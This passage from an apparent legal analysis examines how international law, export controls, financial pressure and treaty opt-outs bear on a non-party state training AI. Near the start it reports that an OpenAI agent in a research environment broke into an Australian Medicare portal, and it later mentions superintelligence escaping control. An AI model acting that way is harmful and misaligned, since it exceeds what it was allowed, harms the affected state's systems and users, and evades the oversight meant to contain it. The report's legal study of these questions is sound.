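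The United States could reply that Australia had no such rules either, and it is hard to condemn a state for lacking a law that the victim also lacked. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though the federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, that nobody had formally reported a crime. The reply will weaken as more countries adopt such laws, because courts judge due diligence by current standards.

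On causation, OpenAI admits that its model did it. Australia would not need to prove damage to establish that the United States had broken a duty, but to obtain compensation it would need to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between its loss and the United States' failure to regulate. OpenAI's reforms would help Australia show this. The company has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and it says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. If such ordinary precautions would have stopped the agent, a law requiring them probably would have too. The flaw in Australia's server would not excuse the United States, since the Court has held that a state may owe reparation for damage that had several causes.

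Australia would have an arguable claim that the United States neglected its duty, but almost no loss to be compensated for. Its government complained to the company and turned to its own law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider" requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time, and another concerns options for making it a crime to fail to prevent them. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties.

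These measures may well influence OpenAI, which wants to do business in Australia. But banning an unsafe product would not have stopped this agent, because the model behind it was never for sale. Preventing such a breach requires rules on what developers do inside their own laboratories, and the home state is in the best position to enforce them.

### The Marshall Islands against nine nuclear powers

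The Marshall Islands has tried to enforce an existing duty against far more powerful states. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014, the Pacific country, which then had about 50,000 people, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. It argued that they had breached a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) places this duty on its parties, and the Marshall Islands argued that customary international law places it on all states.

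The Court can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. Six of the cases did not proceed because the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea had given no general consent and did not agree to these cases. Britain, India and Pakistan had each accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance by declaration, so the Marshall Islands could proceed against them.

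On 5 October 2016, the Court dismissed those three cases as well, without ruling on disarmament. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. For a dispute to exist, the defendant must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the other state positively opposed its views. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The Court found this statement too general because it did not specify what any particular state had done wrong.

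The judges upheld the objection by 9 votes to 7 in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case they split 8 to 8, and the Court's President, Ronny Abraham of France, upheld it with his casting vote. All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted for Britain's objection. Dissenting judges complained that the Court had been more flexible in the past, when it had let the parties' arguments in court count as evidence that they disagreed.

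A letter to each government before filing would probably have avoided the problem. N's note to all UN members about a training ceiling would not be enough for a lawsuit either. To prepare a case against the United States, N would have to write to the US government and identify the conduct it objected to and the rule it thought the United States was breaking. The defendant may still withdraw its consent before the case begins. In February 2017, Britain changed its declaration to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT also consented and took part.

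### Vanuatu and the climate opinion

Vanuatu, another Pacific island state, led a campaign for an *advisory opinion* instead of suing any state. In an advisory opinion, the Court answers a legal question from a UN body. Law students in the region had proposed the idea in 2019. On 29 March 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted the request by consensus, with 132 co-sponsors, according to Power Law Africa's *UN* (2023).

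In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court held unanimously that customary international law obliges states to act with due diligence and cooperate in good faith to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It applied the no-harm rule to a global danger that many states create together, rejecting some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage from one country to another. A state may break this duty by failing to limit the emissions of private companies, or by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels.

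These customary duties are the same for states inside and outside the climate treaties. In some cases, a non-party that cooperates as fully as a party may count as fulfilling them, but a non-party that does not cooperate has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) called the finding significant because countries may leave the treaties, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement.

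The reasoning could help or hurt N. If most states joined a frontier AI treaty and a court treated it as the climate judges treated the climate treaties, N could argue that a developer's home state still had a duty of care even if that state had refused to join. But if N also stayed out, it would have to show that it was properly supervising its own cluster of 4,000 chips.

A state that finds a treaty too weak can join it and still keep its wider rights. In the Court's view, compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state substantially meets its customary duties, but treaty and custom remain separate obligations. When they joined those treaties, several states, including Fiji and Nauru, declared that they kept their rights under the general law on state responsibility. The Court cited such declarations to support its conclusion that the treaties had not replaced that law. A government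 that joined a weak AI agreement could make a similar declaration. The declaration would not make the agreement stricter, but it would make it harder for others to argue later that the government had accepted the agreement's standard as sufficient.

Under the opinion, every state also has a legal interest in protecting the climate, so any state may demand that a violator stop, but only injured states may claim reparation for themselves. For AI, who may complain would depend on the danger. If an agent hacks one country's portal, the complaint belongs to that country. If a project could kill people everywhere, N could argue that every state has a right to object.

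An AI case would still be harder to make. The climate judges could rely on decades of treaties and on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and they described the risk as "indisputably established". Experts disagree much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose reports may eventually narrow the disagreement. The Court also accepted that non-binding texts can help to define due diligence, so the Call for Control might serve as evidence of what a careful government does, even though it creates no customary rule.

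### A lawsuit or an advisory opinion

| | Lawsuit between states | Advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement it needs | The defendant's | A majority of the states voting in the General Assembly |
| What the Court decides | Whether the defendant broke the law, and what it owes | What the law requires |
| Legal effect | Binds both states | Binds nobody |
| Time in the examples above | Two and a half years, ending in dismissal | Two years and four months |

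The need for consent almost completely prevents other states from suing the United States or China at the International Court of Justice. The United States announced in 1985 that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting armed rebels. The Court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China does not accept the Court's general jurisdiction either. A state could still sue under a treaty in which both sides had agreed to let the Court settle disputes, but no frontier AI treaty exists.

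An advisory opinion does not require a defendant's consent. The International Court of Justice (2024) summarises Article 96 of the UN Charter as allowing the General Assembly or the Security Council to request an opinion on any legal question. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and N's vote counts as much as China's. In 1994, the Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against. Abstentions do not count, so an AI request would pass if more states voted for it than against it.

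An advisory opinion can matter even though it isn't binding. In 2019, the Court advised that Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius had been unlawful. Britain rejected the opinion, but two years later a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on it in a binding judgment between Mauritius and the Maldives. Vanuatu has also kept up political pressure by sponsoring, with dozens of other states, a draft UN General Assembly resolution in May 2026 that follows up on the climate opinion, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026).

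No government appears to have asked the Assembly to request an opinion on frontier AI. The Assembly's 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but it contains no request to the Court. The Assembly could ask the Court what existing law requires states to do to prevent AI systems developed on their territory from causing significant harm to others. A general question would be safer than one about OpenAI and Australia, because the Court may decline to give an opinion that would in effect settle a dispute between two states without their consent.

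The sponsors would be taking a risk, because the Court might find that the no-harm rule requires less than they hoped, and developers' home states would then cite the opinion for years. The Court can state only existing law, so it would not invent a compute threshold. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court split 7 to 7 on the central question and, by the President's casting vote, declined to say whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

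An advisory opinion could also take too long. If proceedings lasted as long as those on climate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about thirteenfold in that time, at the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. The Court can move faster when the Assembly asks it to, and its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory took seven months. But Vanuatu spent well over a year gathering support for the climate request before the Assembly voted.

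## Pressure on states that stay outside

Country N has no legal duty to respect a treaty it never joined, but it depends on chips it cannot make and on foreign banks and investors. The governments that control access to these can set conditions on that access, and they can act much faster than a court can give an opinion.

### American control over chips made abroad

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. The US government controls exports of such chips from Taiwan, as well as from the United States, under its *foreign direct product rules*. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that these rules can cover a product with no American content if it is made directly with American software, technology or essential factory equipment. All makers of advanced chips use some of these, so a chip can need an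 American licence even if it never enters the United States.

Few products give one government as much power over buyers as advanced chips do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with the nuclear-related goods that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield proposes using this concentration in a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

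The United States came close to setting up its own worldwide system of chip controls in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none. About 120 countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, would each have had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. A government could have doubled its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security, but none of these countries had a vote on the rule itself.

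In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Diplomatic complaints may therefore have contributed to the decision, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the rule. The department did not formally rescind it until November 2026, when it issued a narrower one, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

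The new rule took effect on 19 November. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips, bringing the total to about 45. The department believes that chips sent to these five countries are especially likely to end up with prohibited users, for example in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the five countries if their suppliers report the sales. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

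The new rule also covers data centres everywhere else. It requires a licence if a data centre gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or some 20 other places access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s by a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows a licence is needed. Chips already abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

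| | Diffusion rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries whose buyers generally need a licence | Most countries outside the 18 close allies | About 45 |
| Limit on each country | About 50,000 chips through 2027 for the middle tier | None |
| Exemption for small orders | Up to about 1,700 chips per buyer each year | None in the 45 countries |
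| Country N's purchase of 4,000 chips | Needs a licence and counts towards N's cap | No licence, if N is not one of the 45 and rents no more than about 750 chips' worth of computing to companies from the restricted countries |

The current rule restricts who gets computing power and sets no ceiling on training, so N's planned language model would not in itself trigger it. But if N rented a fifth of its cluster to a Chinese company, it would need Washington's permission, even though it had already bought the chips. The Commerce Department can add N to the list of countries at any time. It has also said that if a country tolerates evasion, the department may impose import restrictions or put companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods.

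The rule may be weak in American law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre operator might therefore challenge the rule in an American court. N's government can also send the department comments until 19 January 2027, though the department does not have to accept them.

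### Pax Silica and the choice of supplier

The United States also offers incentives. Pax Silica is a non-binding American initiative on the supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. It started in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. On 15 November ten participants signed a further declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration reaffirms that they will cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies, and plans five working groups.

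Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore, one of the first seven members, signed the November declaration the day before the Commerce Department released the rule that names Singapore as a diversion risk. Israel was also a founding member, but its chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers from many other allied countries, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The United Arab Emirates did better, since the department presumes that it will approve the licences that buyers there usually need.

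Washington may also ask members to stay away from China's organisation, WAICO. In August, Reuters saw a draft American letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives that made conflicting demands. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to the Reuters story, which The Indian Express published as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*. Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

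This rivalry gives outsiders some room to bargain. If the United States refuses to sell to N, China may offer its own chips or an open model that N can adapt to its languages. The MIRI draft would end that competition, because both countries would have promised not to supply non-parties with the chips it covers.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has pressured non-members for decades without a treaty. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members but sets standards for more than 200 countries and jurisdictions, as The News International's *Anti-money laundering group suspends Russia* reported. It assesses countries against those standards and publishes a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a black list of those that pose the greatest risk.

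The grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had 22 entries in June 2026, including Bolivia, Kenya, Laos, Nepal and Vietnam. None of the 22 was a FATF member. FATF can list members too, as it did with South Africa in 2023, but non-members have less say over the standards. Most non-members take part through regional bodies that apply the standards but do not make the final decisions about them.

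The grey list does not order anyone to stop doing business with a country, but banks and investors may do so anyway, because checking customers there costs more and a mistake could bring a fine at home. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, using a statistical method that selects which other influences on capital flows to control for.

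That figure is probably at the high end. Kida and Paetzold measured quarterly flows around the time of listing, and their data show a partial rebound afterwards, so the figure is not a loss of 7.6 per cent of a country's annual income. Several earlier studies found small effects or none. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimated a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Its method tries to isolate the effect of the formal listing and leaves out some of what investors did in anticipation, which may partly explain the lower figure. It also found that inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after FATF removed a country from the list.

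Suppose N has an annual GDP of $100 billion. The newer estimate implies that it would lose $325 million to $650 million of inflows in a quarter; the older one implies a loss of $1.9 billion. N's whole cluster cost about $125 million. Nobody knows whether banks would react as strongly to a list of countries with unsupervised AI training. But even a much weaker reaction could cost N more than its language model is worth, and N could not complain of a treaty breach.

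### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

Treaty parties can also agree to trade less with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 4, its parties stopped importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of certain products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. The bans kept producers from escaping the limits by moving abroad, and they gave exporting countries a reason to join.

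Forty-five states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol during its first year. South Korea, which had important exports of cars and electrical goods to protect, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, a first for any treaty.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Article 4. In 1990 the parties also agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for replacing the chemicals. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Industry was also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, N would have to give up the model it wants or seek an exception, and it might well prefer isolation.

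Article 4 also let a non-party trade on the same terms as a party if a meeting of the parties found that it was following the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. Article 4 therefore pressured states to protect the ozone layer, whether or not they signed the treaty.

### Threats before the shipping vote

Powerful states can also use economic pressure to stop others from adopting a rule. In April 2025, a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. Sixty-three states supported it, and the committee was due to adopt it in October. Before then, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The United States also threatened sanctions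 and visa restrictions.

On 17 October the committee voted to delay the decision for a year. Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* gives the count as 57 in favour, 49 against and 21 abstentions. The motion would have failed if five of the states that supported it had voted against it.

Nobody knows exactly how many votes the threats changed. Saudi Arabia and Russia had their own reasons to protect oil, Greece and Cyprus have large shipping interests, and a vote to delay a plan is not the same as a vote to reject it. Still, many of the countries that voted for delay had not declared a position before the vote, and the result was so close that a few governments acting out of fear could have decided it.

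In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop its plan to decarbonize shipping. The plan survived the spring session unchanged, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), and governments scheduled more talks. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reported that on 4 December governments again postponed adoption, until October 2027, and may replace the plan with a weaker one. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, said it might take its case to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

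A request to the Court for an opinion on frontier AI could meet similar pressure. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, but it could threaten individual governments before the vote, and a small country that depends on American trade might find it safer to abstain.

### When economic pressure breaks the law

International law generally lets a state choose its trading partners. The United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did breach a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. A non-party state's best defence against a chip embargo may therefore be a trade commitment that the supplier has already made to it.

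If N belongs to the World Trade Organization, it can invoke the general ban on export restrictions. The supplier would answer that the restriction protects its essential security interests, which WTO law allows in some circumstances. The United States maintains that each country decides this for itself. WTO panels have disagreed with that view since 2019, when one reviewed Russia's use of the exception in a dispute with Ukraine. However, the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to function since December 2019. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing, so N might win its case without getting any chips.

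Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act *retorsion*. Cutting aid, refusing visas and declining to sell chips are usually retorsion. A *countermeasure* is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty commitment, that a state may take in response to another state's breach. Staying outside a treaty breaches no duty, so the parties cannot use countermeasures to force a state to join.

The United States has a weaker legal claim when it regulates sales between two foreign companies. In June 1982 it barred foreign companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, several governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington lifted the ban in November. Today's foreign direct product rules rely on a similar claim of authority. The European governments could defy the 1982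 ban because they were important allies acting together, but N could not defy such rules alone.

Being pressured into a treaty does not usually release a state from it, either. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of developing countries tried to extend this rule to economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. If N joined the MIRI draft only to end a chip embargo, its consent would still bind it.

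### The argument for force in Article XII

The MIRI draft would let its parties go beyond economic pressure. The text of Article XII on If Anyone Builds It lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware as possible Protective Actions. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth would threaten every party.
2. States have a right to defend themselves under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
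3. The threat is so large and could develop so fast that self-defence may require action in advance.
4. A party may therefore act against any state, including a non-party, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to start.

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Charter makes exceptions for action that the Security Council authorises and for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It is hard to describe a training run as an armed attack, even if the drafters are entirely right about superintelligence. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that only the gravest uses of force qualify, and that arming rebels in another country does not. N would be using no force at all. If it carelessly built something dangerous, it might breach its duty to prevent harm to other states, but that would not entitle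 anyone to bomb it.

Timing is a further difficulty. Many states accept that a country may defend itself just before an attack begins. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Article XII requires only that a state "imminently intends" to begin the forbidden work. N could meet that test the day before starting a training run, even if any catastrophe were still years away.

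N's position is worse because the draft presumes that a training run above the ceiling is aimed at superintelligence. The parties might therefore treat 22 days of unauthorised training as the credible evidence that Article XII requires.

The closest precedent is Israel's destruction of a nearly finished Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq never received any, and it expanded its secret weapons programme after the attack. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the Council passed no resolution condemning the strikes. The law on preventive strikes hasn't clearly changed, but a permanent member can veto any Council attempt to enforce it.

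Under Article XII, the parties also agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. They can make that promise about actions against themselves. African states agreed to something similar in 2000 in the founding treaty of the African Union, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the parties cannot waive the rights of a non-party such as N. If a party bombed N's cluster, N could claim self-defence and ask other states for help. The ban on aggression is also peremptory, so the parties could not override it by agreement.

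### The drafters' reply

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt with exceptions would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without worldwide enforcement, someone else would probably take the lead in a couple of years. They also say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that governments already take strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. If a superintelligent system could escape control soon after its creation, a government that waited for an attack before acting would be too late.

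Article XII contains safeguards. Force is a last resort, and a party that uses it must publish its reasons and may take no territory. However, the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and its only initial members are the two states best able to carry out such a strike. The draft also requires parties to limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which could leave many people exposed. According to *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), when combatants struck data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

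The reply is strongest on timing. Some government lawyers also argue that a threat can count as imminent when a state has its last chance to stop it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, included this factor in principles he published in 2012. But those principles concern armed attacks, and they would not make N's training run count as one. It would also be hard to argue that stopping the run was a last chance when other developers passed its scale long ago.

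Every state has a right of self-defence, so the argument also has a consequence its drafters would not welcome. If developing superintelligence justifies a strike, any government that sincerely believed an American or Chinese laboratory was close to building it could claim a right to attack that laboratory now.

The drafters might do better to rely on *necessity*, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the Court accepted that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain to happen, but nobody can yet show that the peril from superintelligence is certain. With stronger evidence, necessity might excuse a cyber operation that interrupted a dangerous training run without damaging anything, but it could not excuse aggression.

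### What Country N could resist

N would have little legal recourse if a country refused to sell it chips, unless that country had agreed otherwise in an earlier treaty. It could not compel foreign banks to lend to it or foreign governments to admit its citizens.

Article XII also mentions asset restrictions. A party could normally bar its own companies from investing in N, but it would have a much weaker legal case for freezing the reserves that N's central bank held abroad. International law gives such reserves special protection, although lawyers disagree about whether that protection covers a freeze that a government orders without going to court. Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, and many of their lawyers justified this as a countermeasure to the invasion of Ukraine. Nobody could use that justification against N, because N has broken no obligation.

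N could also object if a party stopped a ship flying N's flag on the high seas to seize chips, because normally only the flag state may stop a ship there. That right may be of little use, since expensive chips often travel by air through countries that would be parties, where customs officers could hold them under local law.

A cyber operation that physically destroyed N's cluster would probably count as a use of force, just as a bomb would. One that only corrupted the training run is harder to classify. Many governments would say it violated N's sovereignty, but Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. If the operation was unlawful, N could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a commitment to the state responsible, but it could not use force unless the operation amounted to an armed attack.

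N should also make it hard for anyone to present credible evidence against it. It could publish the size and purpose of the training run and invite foreign inspectors to watch, while stating that it did so voluntarily and accepted no duty under the treaty. This would make a claim of self-defence much harder to believe, though it would not satisfy a government that objected to any model above the ceiling.

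An embargo would come too late to stop the planned language model, because N already owns the chips and needs them for only 22 days. It would matter more as those chips failed or became outdated. N would then have to join, offer its suppliers a separate promise, or make do with whatever models others were willing to share.

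## Opt-outs and blocking votes in existing agreements

If Country N joined an agreement after all, it would want some way to object from the inside. States already have three ways of doing this in agreements on health, whaling, fishing, trade, the ozone layer and weapons:

- A *reservation* is a statement that a state makes on joining a treaty, to exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for itself.
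- An *opt-out* is a procedure by which a party escapes a later decision while the others stay bound.
- A *blocking right* is the power of one state, or a group of states, to stop a rule from taking effect for anyone.

A reservation covers only text that exists before a state ratifies. Opt-outs and blocking rights matter more when an agreement's members keep making new decisions, such as lowering a limit over time.

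### Reservations

Under the Vienna Convention, a state must make any reservation by the time it ratifies or accedes. The reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty must not prohibit it. Some treaties allow reservations only on certain points, and others, including the Montreal Protocol and the Rome Statute, allow none.

A valid reservation can protect a state from being sued under a treaty. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it made a reservation to Article IX, which lets the International Court of Justice decide disputes about the convention. No such case could go ahead against the United States without its specific consent. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over their bombing campaign, relying partly on Article IX. The Court removed the case against the United States from its list within five weeks. But other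 states can also invoke a reservation against the state that made it, so the United States could not have used Article IX to sue Yugoslavia without Yugoslavia's consent.

Other parties may object to a reservation, but this usually changes little, because the treaty still applies between the two states except for the part the reservation covers. An objecting state that wants no treaty relations at all must say so clearly. The Netherlands did this when it declared that it did not consider the United States a party to the Genocide Convention. A state that does not object within twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation.

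Lawyers disagree about what happens when a reservation is invalid. In the *Belilos* case of 1988, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a Swiss declaration that limited the right to a fair trial, and held that Switzerland was still bound by the whole convention. Critics replied that Switzerland had never consented to the convention without the declaration. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed, as a compromise, that a state with an invalid reservation remains a full party unless it has shown that it did not want to join without the reservation. A government that would rather stay out than lose its reservation should therefore say so in writing when it joins.

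### Health regulations, where silence means consent

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations (IHR) set out how countries must detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. Amendments bind every member except those that reject them or make reservations in time, according to a European Union decision on the latest amendments. This reverses the usual rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The South Centre (2025), a think tank set up by developing countries, contrasts the regulations with the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which requires ratification.

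WHO members adopted the latest amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The Director-General formally notified governments on 19 September, giving them ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or make reservations, according to a ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament. Britain did neither, and the amendments took effect for it in September 2025.

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had eighteen months to decide instead of ten, because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the period.

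The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It was already leaving the WHO, but its health department (HHS) and State Department said in a joint statement that the amendments would have become binding anyway. They complained of vague terms, pressure to adopt digital health documents and undue WHO influence on American health policy. HHS also claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. Experts told FactCheck.org that this was "entirely untrue" (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025).

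The error made no legal difference, because a government can reject an amendment for any reason or none. The South Centre notes that a few other countries also rejected the amendments. A reservation to the regulations faces more scrutiny than a rejection. If at least a third of the other states object and the government will not withdraw the reservation, the World Health Assembly can refuse it by majority vote.

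Treating silence as consent helps a rule take effect quickly. Almost every country accepted the 2024 amendments within fifteen months of their adoption, whereas many treaties take years to get enough ratifications. But this approach can also bind a government that never made a decision, perhaps because its health ministry had no lawyer free to read the text. Every state has the same right to opt out, but it needs staff to do so in time.

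### Whaling and the ninety-day objection

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 has an older opt-out. Three-quarters of the members voting can change catch limits, and the change takes effect after 90 days. A government that objects within that time is not bound by the change and does not have to give a reason. A single objection also delays the change for everyone by another 90 days, so that other governments can decide whether to still accept a limit that a competitor has refused.

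In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, but Peru soon withdrew its objection. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and still hunts minke whales. The United States considered trade sanctions against Norway in 1993, but President Bill Clinton did not impose them.

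Japan had the same legal right but gave it up. Its boats caught large amounts of fish in American waters, and US law allowed the government to cut a country's access to those waters if it undermined whale conservation. Under this threat, Japan agreed in 1984 to withdraw its objection. By 1988 the United States had ended Japan's access anyway, in favour of its own fishing industry. Japan continued to hunt whales under permits for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In 2019 Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

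Iceland used a reservation instead. It did not object in 1982, and the deadline had long passed by the time it wanted to resume whaling. It left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the ban, which the other members accepted by a single vote. Several governments protested that Iceland was getting around the deadline. Their objection was reasonable, since a deadline means little if a state can leave and rejoin on better terms. But if the members had refused the reservation, Iceland would have remained outside the convention, with no obligations under it.

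The whaling opt-out kept some dissenting countries in the convention, where they still had to share data and attend meetings. It did this by letting the countries most interested in whaling exempt themselves from the main limit on it.

### South Pacific fisheries, where an objector must give reasons

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) makes it much harder to object. Its most contested decisions concern the Chilean jack mackerel. Fishing fleets caught five million tonnes of it in 1995, and by the end of 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to about 3 per cent of its unfished level. If each country could refuse its share of the catch limit, the total catch would soon exceed what the stock could sustain.

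The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) explain how the objection procedure works:

1. The organisation's Commission tries to decide by consensus. If the chair concludes that this has failed, a three-quarters majority can decide questions of substance.
2. A member may object within 60 days, but only on the ground that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the organisation's convention or the law of the sea.
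3. The objector must at the same time adopt its own measure, which must be "equivalent in effect" to the decision it rejects.
4. A panel of independent experts has 45 days to report on whether the grounds are justified and whether the substitute is equivalent.

The objector is exempt from the decision to the extent of its objection, unless the panel's findings lead to a different result under the convention.

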